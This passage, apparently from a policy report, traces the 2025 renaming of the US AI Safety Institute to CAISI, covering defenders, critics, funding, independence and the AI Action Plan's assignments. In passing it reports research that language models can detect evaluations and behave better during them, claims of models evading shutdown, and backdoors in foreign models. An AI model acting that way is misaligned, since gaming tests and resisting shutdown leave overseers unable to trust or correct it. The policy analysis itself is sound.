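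The sixth assignment makes that argument harder to defend. If the center found a serious weakness in a leading American model, publishing the finding would warn customers, but it would also help any foreign government that wanted stricter rules for American AI, which the center was supposed to guard against. Comparisons with adversaries' systems create a similar pressure, because the administration would rather see a poor result for a Chinese model than for an American one. The risk is greater in decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as which model to test next and which report to hold back, than in the tests themselves. Neither pressure shows that the center's scientists would distort a test.

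Publishing the center's test questions and settings offers some protection, because other laboratories can then repeat its work on a foreign model with public weights, though not on an American model that the developer has not released. Under the remit, the conflict of interest was therefore strongest in the tests that were hardest to check. The remit included no safeguard, such as outside reviewers or a rule protecting the staff's findings from political changes.

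### Lutnick's quotation and the two readings

Lutnick's statement in the press release drew more attention than any of the assignments. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", then promised in the next sentence that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

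Lutnick's complaint was wrong about AISI, which could neither issue binding rules nor censor anyone. He may have meant Biden's AI policy in general, or he may have been writing for an audience that already associated "safety" with control over speech. Either way, he made it sound as if he were abolishing a voluntary testing program that he was in fact continuing.

Readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same page. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* interpreted Lutnick as saying that the center would not abandon safety concerns. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described a pivot "toward national security and deregulation". Advocates were divided in the same way. ARI's statement, published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed a "continuation of the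 Institute's core mission". Oduro, however, wrote that the government was no longer interested in collaborating on AI safety.

The six assignments are better evidence of what the center's staff would do than the quotation is, because they name specific tasks and NIST kept them through a second renaming. The quotation is some evidence about the staff's superior, who had just associated the center's previous work with censorship. He could cut the center's budget or stop a report, and nothing in the assignments limited what he could do.

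### No money, staff numbers or statute

The statement gives no budget, headcount or director's name for the center. Its new duties of assessing foreign models, their spread and their hidden weaknesses require specialists and computing power, and in January AISI had "more than two dozen" employees for all its work. Without new money, the same staff would have to divide their time between adversaries' systems and tests of American ones. Axios had warned on May 29 that the resources the administration put into NIST would show more about its priorities than the name.

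The signs that week were poor. Lutnick faced criticism from both parties at a Senate hearing on his department's budget request. Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, pointed to $325 million in proposed cuts at NIST. *Commerce Secretary Lutnick defends plans to cut NIST manufacturing program* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the cuts included ending a program for small manufacturers. The presentation that told NIST's advisory committee about the center also listed eight people under leadership changes, and seven of them, including the agency's director, were in acting roles.

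The renaming also did not give the center a firmer legal basis. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (January 2026) reported that Representative Obernolte still planned to introduce a bill to codify the center.

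## Groups that defended the renamed center, summer 2025

The change came with no new budget or statute, so groups that wanted to welcome it had little to go on except the six assignments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed it on that basis the same week. In the statement MacKenzie published, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited it to support from both parties, industry and the public. He approved of the parts of the remit that covered security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and the risks of both domestic and foreign models, which he took as a sign that the administration understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". He said lawmakers now had to make sure the center had "sufficient resources and authority".

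Carson had taken the same position on Britain's renaming in February. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had also promoted AISI in business terms. Its press release about a letter from more than 20 technology founders and executives included a comment that programs like AISI were "squarely on the pro-innovation side". The U.S. Department of Commerce used the phrase "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its June announcement, so ARI could accept the department's language without retracting anything it had said.

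The statement closed with two points that were generous to the administration. ARI wrote that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI began under the first Trump administration. NIST's work on AI standards did go back to 2019, but the first published government test of a frontier model before its release dates from 2024. ARI also noted that the president's budget would maintain funding for AI research, though that didn't guarantee money for the center. ARI did not mention the $325 million in proposed cuts to NIST that Senator Moran raised that week.

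### Other advocates and commentators

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a June 2025 memo, made the most detailed case for building on the center. A fellow in the federation's AI safety program wrote it, so it is not a formal federation position. The fellow praised the center for "rigorous model evaluations" that had earned it credibility with companies and officials. The center was only weeks old, so AISI had done those evaluations, and the fellow was treating the two as one body.

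But the fellow thought the center was far too small. The memo puts its funding at $10 million a year, calls that funding "precarious" and says the British institute had about ten times as much. The annual gap may have been different, because the only British figure the memo gives is £100 million in initial funding. The fellow proposed an enlarged "CAISI+" with $67 million to $155 million a year and 80 to 150 technical staff. It would test models for deception and power-seeking as well as for their usefulness in making weapons. Some of those tests require a model's weights, which foreign governments would like to steal, so the fellow also wanted a computing facility that could withstand break-ins by a state. The fellow accepted the center's new name but not its short list of risks, adding loss of human control, and described the enlarged center's job as leading "National AI Safety".

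The Federation of American Scientists (2024) had also supported the institute under its old name. In July 2024, it joined ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, in a letter from 50 groups asking senators to authorize AISI in law. No statement on the 2025 renaming has been found from ITI, Encode, the Institute for Progress, SeedAI (another AI policy group) or the policy analyst Peter Wildeford. Encode and the Institute for Progress had joined ARI in endorsing Lutnick's confirmation, but that does not show that they defended the renamed center. They may have disliked the change, raised it privately with officials or had other priorities that month.

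The Institute for Progress had taken a position on one of the center's new assignments, looking for backdoors in AI models, before the assignment was made. In testimony prepared for the House science committee in April, Fist warned that Chinese models could contain backdoors "that we have no good way of detecting". That was a good reason to assign someone to look for them, but also a reason to doubt that a few dozen people could find them soon.

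*The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, reported in the week of the renaming that the Center for AI Policy, a likely participant in the defense, had shut down for lack of money. That group had made the bluntest appeal to catastrophic risk in February, and it was the only advocacy group besides ARI to sign the March letter to Lutnick on AI. ARI was therefore prominent among the defenders in June partly because the Center for AI Policy had closed.

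Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly commentary on AI, did not take a side, and his verdict was "Hard to say". In *AI 119 Goodbye AISI* he found the center's planned actions "remarkably similar" to what AISI had been doing. He thought the new name might be a meaningless gesture to placate people such as Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. He also thought the center might end up fighting efforts to make AI secure.

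### Why trade associations welcomed the center

Software trade associations quickly approved of the change, for reasons that only partly overlapped with ARI's. The Business Software Alliance published *BSA Welcomes Creation of Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) on June 4. In it, Aaron Cooper, the group's head of global policy, said he hoped the center would bring "clarity and consistency" to the American approach to AI testing. He liked the idea of one main contact for industry within the government, and looked forward to learning more about the center's work. He did not mention dangerous capabilities, the center's budget or its legal powers.

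The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) also put out a statement supporting Lutnick's plans, according to its June newsletter (SIIA, 2025). The newsletter adds that NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, had replied to the March letter and thanked SIIA for supporting the agency's AI work. It does not report him saying anything about staff or testing.

These associations had a commercial reason to want a voluntary federal tester. In the same month, SIIA was lobbying against New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and calling for uniform national rules in response to a proposed ban on state AI laws. A center that companies could work with by choice was much more attractive to them than regulation by 50 state legislatures. Carson's request for "authority" conflicted with that interest if he meant the power to require tests. The associations and ARI agreed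 that the center should exist, and they could put off arguing about whether companies should be able to refuse its tests.

### Functions and the name

The case for accepting the new name is roughly that the center's work matters more than the name Lutnick gave it, and that describing the work as security gives Republicans a reason to support it. Carson said the mission had survived the renaming and pointed to bipartisan support. The Federation of American Scientists' fellow also cited support in Congress. Another part of the case is that public praise commits officials to the testing they have announced, while public attacks could lead them to close a body that no statute protects. None of the published statements makes these last two arguments, which are inferred from what the defenders did and from the center's weak legal position.

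The claim about the center's functions had good support in June 2025. FedScoop and Transformer, neither of which was campaigning for the center, both concluded that it would do much the same work as before. The U.S. Department of Commerce later reported that the interagency testing taskforce AISI had set up in 2024 was still expanding under the center in May 2026, which is consistent with that conclusion.

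However, the center could have kept most of its functions and still lost an important one. Carvao, in *From Safety to Secure Innovation*, agreed that it retained some of AISI's core objectives but pointed out that security is narrower than safety. Security covers technical and operational problems, while safety can also include AI's effects on people and institutions. Transformer cited the journalist Garrison Lovely's observation that Commerce had not mentioned loss of control. Carson claimed that the "core mission" had continued but never defined it, so his claim would be hard to disprove. It held on paper if he meant testing for cyber and biological dangers, but the June text did not settle it if he meant understanding whether advanced AI can be controlled.

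Mowshowitz asked why the center would look for backdoors only in adversaries' systems. He argued that a patriot could accept that an American company's model might also have a backdoor, and that the government would need to know. The department's introduction to the assignments partly addresses this by promising to identify "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad". Carson's reading, that the center would examine domestic as well as foreign models, had some basis in that text. But the introduction is a statement of purpose, and the assignment that mentions backdoors covers only adversaries' systems. Mowshowitz allowed that Lutnick might know all this and have chosen his words for how they sounded.

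### Republican support and its price

The best evidence that security language attracted Republicans predates the renaming. On May 23, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, urged Lutnick to expand AISI's role (House China Committee, 2025). They called the January release of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model a wake-up call and praised the institute's "unique technical expertise". They wanted the institute to assess the most advanced Chinese models and compare them with American ones, help companies prevent the theft of their technology, and prepare for developments in the competition with China.

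Lutnick gave the center the first part of that work eleven days later. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, linked the two events in its June newsletter and said his announcement endorsed the committee's goal. The federation's fellow also cited the letter as evidence that the center had support in Congress.

Yet Moolenaar had asked for a larger AI Safety Institute, under that name. His letter shows that work on China could win over a senior Republican, but not that anyone had to drop the word "safety" to do it. Perhaps the White House was harder to please than the committee, as Mowshowitz's guess about Sacks suggests. The center could also do everything on the committee's list without access to unreleased American models, so Republicans who supported the center did not necessarily support the access that made it unusual.

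Republicans continued to praise the center on security grounds. In January 2026, Babin endorsed the administration's plan to empower the center to help protect critical infrastructure from China and other threats (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*). A letter published in June by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, praised the center's partnerships with leading American laboratories and its public work on weaknesses in Chinese models. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining in the center as concerns about national security grew. The security concerns that gave members of Congress a reason to value the center may also have led the White House to control it more tightly. The defenders' statements from June 2025 do not consider that possibility.

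### Whether praise binds officials

Commerce had publicly promised voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations. If ARI and the trade associations endorsed those promises, their praise could plausibly make the promises harder to abandon, because an official who did so would disappoint friendly groups, including business groups whose opinion Lutnick cared about. This works best when a promise is specific. Commerce had not said how many models the center would test or by what date, so a single test a year would have kept its promise on evaluations.

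Praise could also make later cuts easier. If Commerce had halved the center's staff in the autumn, an official defending the cut could have quoted ARI as saying that the core mission had continued. ARI would then have had to explain why it no longer thought so, while groups that had condemned the renaming would have had no praise to take back.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also had an interest in sounding pleased, because it had endorsed Lutnick in February and would need his department's attention again. It might have published much the same statement if it was worried about the new remit but wanted to stay on speaking terms, so the statement is weak evidence of what its leaders thought of the change. Positions that risked displeasing the same audience are better evidence, and ARI did take some. When members of Congress later proposed a bill to codify the center with $10 million,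 ARI responded that a national framework should begin with "mandatory testing and evaluation, not preemption". That was unwelcome to both Lutnick, who had promised not to regulate, and the trade associations. ARI's praise in June 2025 had evidently not committed it to settling for what Lutnick offered. In February 2026, both ARI and SIIA supported another bill that would authorize the center, according to endorsements collected by the Office of Senator Young (2026).

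Zvi Mowshowitz faced a similar problem over the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July. He had focused on its specific proposals, many of which he liked. After talking to a critic, he conceded that he should have said more clearly that he thought its rhetoric and the administration's overall direction were "terrible", and he was sad to see how positive everyone else had been. Another reader disagreed, arguing that "a zillion people" were already commenting on the rhetoric and that Mowshowitz was more useful when he stuck to specifics. That advice is sensible as long as other people really are criticizing the rhetoric. If every group decides it is more useful on specifics, officials hear only approval. ARI's strategy had the same weakness, because it depended partly on critics whom ARI did not join.

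### Whether attacks could have closed the center

AISI's supporters had good reason to be nervous. CSET recalled that the institute had seemed "in limbo" before the renaming, and Commerce could still close the center without asking Congress. Supporters who remembered the threatened layoffs could reasonably have seen a public quarrel with Lutnick as risky, with little to gain.

By June, though, the danger of closure had probably fallen. Lutnick had announced the center in his own name and called it a reform, so closing it soon afterward would have meant abandoning his own initiative. Criticism from safety advocates also might not have hurt the center with the officials most hostile to it. If Lutnick had chosen the new name to reassure people who distrusted the word "safety", complaints that safety had been abandoned would have helped reassure them, and a warm welcome from safety advocates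 might have made them suspicious. This is speculative, as is the claim that attacks would have led to closure. No official is known to have threatened to close the center in response to criticism.

The likelier risk of attacking the center was losing access. A group that called the center a sham would have found it harder to advise the center's staff or ask Lutnick for more money. That would have mattered to ARI, which mainly asked for resources and authority for the center, but much less to a group with no prospect of influencing the department.

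### What the defenders' view predicted

ARI's position implied that certain things would happen if the mission had really continued, so later events could count against that position, although ARI did not publish a list of forecasts.

| Part of evaluation capacity | What the defenders' view implied | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The center would keep evaluating American models as well as foreign ones, including some before release | Published work almost entirely on Chinese models, or American models tested only after release |
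| Agreements | The arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI would survive, and other developers might sign | Developers withdrawing, or agreements that led to no tests |
| Money | With Republican support, Congress could give the center stable and larger funding | A budget still near $10 million, or cuts that its supporters in Congress did not stop |
| Independence | Technical staff would still choose methods and report unwelcome results about American models | Political officials delaying reports, choosing results or removing the people who produced them |

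Later events supported the prediction about agreements. In May 2026, Axios reported that the center had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so leading developers still treated the renamed center as worth working with. The companies had their own reasons to sign, including a wish for good relations with the administration, so the defenders' praise did not necessarily persuade them.

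Carson called funding a "challenge for lawmakers", asking Congress for money without predicting that it would agree. The defenders' view implied that Congress was more likely to agree once the center had a remit Republicans liked. The federation's fellow was less confident that Congress would fund the center, and suggested that a foundation supporting NIST might cover part of any shortfall.

The defenders offered least on the center's independence. Carson did not explain whether "authority" meant power over companies or protection from the center's own superiors, and the trade associations did not raise the subject. The fellow came closest to addressing it, proposing a five-year authorization, a review by the Government Accountability Office after three years and a National Academies study of the center's technical rigor. But the same plan would make the center's director the principal adviser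 on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. That role would make the center's warnings harder to ignore, but it would also give the officials with the most reason to influence the testers' reports closer contact with them.

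## Groups that saw the government giving up on AI safety, summer 2025

Critics worried most about who would hold the center accountable, which its defenders had said little about. The fullest known case against the renaming appeared on July 3, 2025, in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, which had published Oduro's objections two weeks earlier. Its lead author was Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and former IBM executive, who wrote it with two Harvard undergraduates, Mizuki Yashiro and Shaurya Jeloka.

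Carvão and colleagues thought the two names reflected competing ideas of how to govern AI, one that prioritizes long-term risks and accountability to the public and another that prioritizes innovation, speed and global competition. They associated AISI with accountability and thought Lutnick was moving the center toward speed, in line with OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They asked who would now define the "standards" in the center's name and what would happen to the safety protocols AISI was supposed to advance.

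They also insisted that the change of wording was "no accident". The earlier name that Axios had reported partly supports them, since it included "Safety" and someone must have decided to remove the word. But the draft with that name listed largely the same duties, so the removal may reflect the audience Lutnick wanted to please more than any new plan for testing.

AISI also provided less public accountability than the article implies, because nobody outside the government could require it to test a model or release a report. Carvão and colleagues listed "streamlined approvals" among the administration's aims, although neither AISI nor the center approved models. Much of what the public lost in June was a stated purpose that AISI had only begun to act on.

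Carvão and colleagues wanted to keep the center. They wrote that, "if positioned well", it could be a "crucial first node" in a wider system of oversight. That system might include sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, and regulatory organizations run jointly by several interest groups. They wanted the center to be open about how it set standards, preserve long-term safety research and give academics and the public a meaningful role in its work.

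Carvão had been more positive about the center a month earlier. In *From Safety to Secure Innovation*, written the day after Lutnick's announcement, he found the commitment to standards reassuring and said it matched what congressional staff had told him in April. He asked Congress to authorize and fund the center permanently, with a mission that reflected a broader range of views, and ended by wondering whether security would be enough. The center's remit was the same in July, but he and his co-authors had added an argument about public opinion.

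### What 10,068 comments can show

Carvão and colleagues concluded that the renaming ignored civil society, based on the public comments that the White House had collected for its AI Action Plan. They reported that 41 percent of Big Tech submissions supported "accelerationism", while close to 94 percent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety.

The comment period ended on March 15, according to NITRD, the federal program that published the responses. That was eleven weeks before Lutnick announced the center, so the comments can show what people wanted from AI policy in general, but not how they reacted to the renaming.

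In *The People Have Spoken*, a working paper without formal review, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to classify each comment's sender as Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society. The model also gave each comment two of six labels: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. It discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

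In an initial comparison, Gemini's labels matched those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about 99 percent of the time for the type of sender and about 85 percent of the time for the worldview. Carvão and colleagues then chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, refined its instructions and corrected a few errors by hand. They do not report checking the labels against human readers' judgments, and agreement between two models is weak evidence of accuracy because both can make the same mistake. They posted the extracted data, so others can check the work.

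The 41 percent figure cannot be a share of Big Tech submissions, although the article describes it that way, because six of the 16 companies would be 38 percent and seven would be 44 percent. It matches 13 of the 32 labels that the companies received. If the figure comes from those labels, and no company received the same label twice, then 13 of the 16 companies had "accelerationist" as one of their two labels. The article would then have understated how common the view was among large companies. But the group also included Lockheed Martin, Uber and Verizon, and fewer than half of its members were leading developers of AI models.

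A bigger problem with the 94 percent figure is that copyright complaints made up roughly nine in ten of the comments that Carvão and colleagues counted as Civil Society. The Institute for Progress (IFP) analyzed the same comments in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) and found that individuals had sent 9,313 of them, about 93 percent. Around 95 percent of those individual comments concerned AI and copyright, and more than 90 percent were extremely short and had little substance. Carvão and colleagues instructed Gemini to prefer the "public interest AI" label when a comment focused on consent or on fairness to creators. An illustrator angry about the use of her drawings would therefore have counted toward the 94 percent, whether or not she had any opinion about testing models for dangerous abilities. The Civil Society group also included JPMorgan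 Chase, PepsiCo and every trade association.

Organizations' submissions are more useful evidence about the center. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions most likely to contain substantive ideas. Organizations named NIST more often than any other specific office, and NIST and AISI together accounted for about 8 percent of the recommendations that assigned a task to a particular body. Recurring requests included full funding for a hub of government experts, such as AISI, to evaluate models and develop technical standards, and a "well-funded & authorized" AI Security Institute. Some organizations therefore supported government testing in March 2025, and some of their requests already used the language of security.

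The working paper also complicates the article's choice between accountability and speed. It defines a national security hawk as someone who sees AI as a strategic asset in global competition and defense, which describes the center's work on adversaries' systems better than "accelerationist" does. Someone who mainly wants speed has little use for government testing of American models, but someone worried about attacks on the country may badly want models tested, whoever built them. Anthropic, which Carvão and colleagues describe as both a safety advocate and a hawk, had asked the administration to preserve AISI and to build national security evaluations with NIST, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. Apart from Anthropic's willingness to accept mandatory tests, much of that request resembles what Lutnick announced in June.

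### Other critics and a missing voice

Most of the other criticism that summer concerned the AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Trump’s AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*, called the plan "reckless" and accused the administration of putting corporate profits ahead of safety and accountability. No Public Citizen statement on the renaming has been found. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, was equally hostile, describing the plan as written by "Big Tech interests". These statements show a broad distrust of the administration's AI policy, but they don't show what either group thought of the center.

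Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology and consumer rights, opposed the administration's approach to AI but evidently valued the kind of work the center did. In *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, its senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, called the plan a "handout" to powerful companies. He also described it as divided between "political posturing and serious science", and counted its continued work on AI evaluation among the signs that experts' comments had reached the White House.

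The Center for AI Policy would probably have objected on grounds of catastrophic risk, but it was closing. After it failed to get funding from its traditional donors, its director, Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to shut down within 30 days without new money. He predicted that closure would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard. The issue of Transformer that reported the shutdown also noted the launch of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety advocacy group that did not yet have those relationships.

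The critics were also divided. *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, says divisions between "safetyists and skeptics" have often stalled regulation. Safetyists worry most about what advanced AI might do, while skeptics tend to distrust such predictions and focus on harm that companies are already causing. The 94 percent figure combines three labels, so it doesn't show this division. Both camps could dislike the new name, but they had lost different things, and a change that satisfied one might not help the other.

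### Civil rights work without a home

Oduro mainly objected that the institute no longer had a place for work on discrimination. In the submissions that Carvão and colleagues reviewed, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights listed lost loans, wrongful arrests, worse health care and barriers to housing among the harms of AI systems already in use. In other submissions, Microsoft and IBM cited NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks as a model for regulation, and the software company Workday advertised that it had adopted the framework. If NIST stopped treating discrimination as part of good testing, companies that follow its guidance would have less reason to look for it.

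The counterargument is that the AI Safety Institute had done little of this work and had no power to give civil rights groups what they asked for in March. The Leadership Conference wanted legally enforceable bias audits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the public to be able to comment before agencies bought AI systems.

Studying discrimination also depends less on access to models before release, which was AISI's special advantage. Researchers can examine a hiring or lending system once it is in use, although they may need a court order or a state law to get the data. But the change did end the prospect of the institute developing accepted methods for measuring bias, which would have helped the states and courts that can act on it.

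### Dangers the remit did not name

Critics more concerned with catastrophe pointed out that the center's remit did not mention loss of control. Carvão and colleagues accepted that the security of AI systems is well documented and measurable, but called a focus on it "potentially narrow" compared with a commitment to preventing catastrophic threats from new models.

Evidence on loss of control was accumulating that same week. Transformer noted new research by Apollo, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI, which found that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. This is a problem for government testers because a model that detects a test might behave better during it than it would for customers. The newsletter also quoted Judd Rosenblatt, who had written in the Wall Street Journal about models evading shutdown and called getting AI to follow such instructions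 an unsolved research problem. It pointed readers to a criticism of his article by the policy writer Dean Ball. The subject was hard to dismiss as too speculative to test, because researchers could already run experiments on it, whether or not Rosenblatt was right about the danger.

Defenders of CAISI's remit could reply that Commerce's list of risks was only illustrative, and they had a better argument once the Action Plan came out in July. Brad Carson of ARI said that the plan's proposals on biosecurity, interpretability, evaluations and incident response were a chance to learn about the large risks of frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. Interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers internally, might help researchers detect a model that hides its intentions, so an administration determined to ignore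 loss of control would have had little reason to include it.

But a plan for the whole government did not add loss of control to the center's own list of priorities. The center had a small staff and new duties on foreign models, so it would have to leave some work undone. It might also have more trouble recruiting specialists in loss of control if its public description did not mention the subject. The critics were right about this gap, though in the summer of 2025 they could not yet know whether the staff would fill it.

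### A tester told to help the industry

The third objection was that a body meant to promote American AI companies could not be trusted to judge them. Oduro disliked its role as industry's main contact, and Carvão and colleagues thought its aims were converging with those of companies that wanted less regulation. At the gala in June, Lutnick had called it a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to a report collected by Ground News' *Trump Says Goodbye To The AI Safety Institute*. Because participation is voluntary, a company can withdraw after a bad result.

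Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) offered a possible reply in March, before the renaming, arguing that rushing untrustworthy models to market without adequate review scares customers away. On that view, strict testing helps the industry, and the center's two purposes support each other.

This works best for faults that hurt the customer. A bank that buys an unreliable model will notice the mistakes and may pay more for one that a competent outsider has checked. But when a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims may not be customers, and the customers may prefer the model because it refuses fewer requests. The Brookings commentary itself says that governments must make sure companies have the right financial incentives, which implies that customers do not supply all of them.

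AISI also relied on companies for access, and it still reported that Claude's safeguards failed, so dependence on the industry does not by itself prevent honest testing. However, AISI, unlike CAISI, had no duty to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

The openness that Carvão and colleagues wanted would have helped with part of this, because if the center had to explain how it chose its standards, outsiders could see whether it had simply adopted a company's preferences. Openness would have helped much less with confidential tests of unreleased models, which the public might not know about.

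### What the critics expected, and what they could do about it

The critics did not publish a list of forecasts, any more than ARI had. Their view still implied several things that later events could confirm or contradict:

- The center would publish mostly on foreign models and on security weaknesses, with little or nothing on loss of control or discrimination. Regular research on controlling advanced American models would count against this.
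- Bad results about American models would appear later and in less detail than bad results about Chinese ones. A prompt report of a serious flaw in a leading American model would count against this.
- Companies would have more influence over the center's standards than universities or public interest groups. Evidence that outside comments had changed a standard against the industry's wishes would count against this.
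- Officials would point to voluntary testing as a reason not to make testing compulsory. Support from the Commerce Department for mandatory tests would count against this.

New agreements with developers would not settle the dispute. Defenders would take them as proof that companies still valued the center's testing, but critics also had reason to expect companies to sign agreements with an office that could not hurt them. The results of the agreements would be more informative, especially if the center found something a company did not want to publish.

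A clash between the center and the White House would be awkward for both the critics and the defenders. It would support the critics' distrust of political officials and show that the defenders had worried too little about the center's independence. But it would also suggest that the people doing the tests had not given up on safety, even if their superiors had, a distinction the critics did not make when they complained about "the government."

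Some groups responded with public pressure. In July, more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental justice and other groups launched the People's AI Action Plan as an alternative to the administration's plan. The AI Now Institute announced the launch, and Public Citizen published the same announcement as *People’s AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight*. The coalition challenged the whole direction of federal AI policy, so even a successful campaign might not have changed which models the center tested.

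The fight over a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws had shown that pressure could still work that summer. In June, Transformer reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, opposed the moratorium, and that 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, had appealed to Congress. By the time Carvão and colleagues published their article, the Senate had removed the moratorium from its budget bill. But its opponents only had to stop Congress from passing it, and they had Republican allies with a stake in their own states' powers. Critics of the center would have had to persuade Lutnick to change an office he controlled, and few of them had much influence with him.

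The failure of the moratorium also left advocates free to turn to state laws and independent auditors. This made sense for groups that mainly cared about discrimination, because states could pass rules that companies had to obey. State action was a poorer substitute for the center's work on national security, since a state agency could not easily draw on classified intelligence about biological or cyber threats. If groups worried about loss of control also shifted their effort to the states, the center would hear from fewer people who wanted it to test for that risk.

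Carvão and ARI both asked Congress to give the center money and a firmer legal position. In its response to the Action Plan, collected by Tech Policy Press, ARI also called the plan's targeting of state AI safeguards a "cause for concern". Carvão wanted a statute to protect and broaden the center's mission, so that the center answered to more than the companies and the security agencies. But some of the Republicans who might vote for such a statute liked the center partly because its mission was narrow.

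## The center's new assignments and first published tests, July 2025 to March 2026

Defenders and critics had both taken positions before the renamed center published any test results. The center received its next instructions on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, when the White House released its AI Action Plan. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), names the center in 16 recommendations.

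### The tasks in the Action Plan

One recommendation asked federal agencies, including the center, to make recruiting leading AI researchers a priority. The other 15 covered four kinds of work:

- The center would lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers, and help keep a set of such tests up to date. It would also check adversaries' systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence, and study how far Chinese models censor answers or repeat Communist Party talking points.
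- It would join a research program on understanding and controlling AI systems, help organize a hackathon in which academics tested such systems, and hold meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations.
- It would help write guidelines for agencies that test AI themselves, standards for high-security data centers, and an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies.
- It would help developers guard against hackers and insider threats, share information about threats to AI security, help prepare for AI incidents, and contribute to intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

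This was a long list for such a small office. The White House attached no money to it, and only the twice-yearly meetings had a set frequency.

Much of the first group repeated the June remit, but the White House added a reason for testing American models. According to the plan, the United States leads in AI, so the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Carson, of ARI, had not explained in February how testing American models would help the country compete. The plan gave an explanation that an official could accept without distrusting any American company.

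Under the plan, the center had to publish results from only one of its testing duties, the study of censorship in Chinese models, and only "as appropriate". It could therefore follow the plan without publishing anything about American models.

The plan went further than the June remit on loss of control. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, would lead a new research program on interpretability, "AI control systems" and resistance to deliberate attacks. The White House justified the program by saying that the armed forces can't easily rely on a system whose behavior nobody can predict. The program filled part of the gap that critics had rightly seen in the June text, although the center would only be a partner in the work.

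Civil rights groups suffered another setback when the White House told NIST, the center's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks, which companies already used. Oduro, of Data & Society, had objected in June that the center had no place for work on discrimination.

### How defenders and critics answered

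ARI claimed some credit for the AI Action Plan. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, MacKenzie listed national security evaluations, incident response and research on control among the proposals that ARI had shared with the administration. Carson described the plan as "increasing oversight of AI systems" while avoiding firm regulation. In *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, also written for ARI, Nonnecke compared the planned evaluations to "FDA approvals". That comparison was too generous, because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market and the plan gave the center no such power over a model. Nonnecke also warned that officials could use the plan's vague demand for "objective" AI in government contracts to exclude developers for political reasons.

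Other supporters were more cautious. Bullock (2025), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, put the section on national security evaluations first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. He thought both parties should want the government to have the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" for that work, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. A researcher at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, looked forward to the proposed system for spotting and responding to incidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* praised the center's proposed role but predicted that the plan would "remain aspirational" without money, staff and clear timelines. It also objected to the changes to NIST's framework, calling bias in AI "a proven, measurable phenomenon". If so, discrimination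 would meet Commerce's own test of a "demonstrable" risk.

Many of the critics' complaints concerned other parts of the plan, especially its pressure on states that regulate AI. In the reactions that Tech Policy Press collected, nobody objected to the center testing models for national security risks. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose chief executive had defended AISI in February, called the plan a "missed opportunity" and said the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth", but he listed the plan's support for AI evaluations among its positive elements. Public Citizen, a harsher critic, continued its opposition in September with a statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025). The center could not supply the protections Public Citizen asked for, because it had no rules to enforce.

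The two sides therefore agreed more about testing than their statements about the renaming had suggested. They still disagreed about whether voluntary testing was an achievement in itself or too little to matter without binding rules. The center's first results under its new name did not settle that disagreement, because they concerned a foreign company.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

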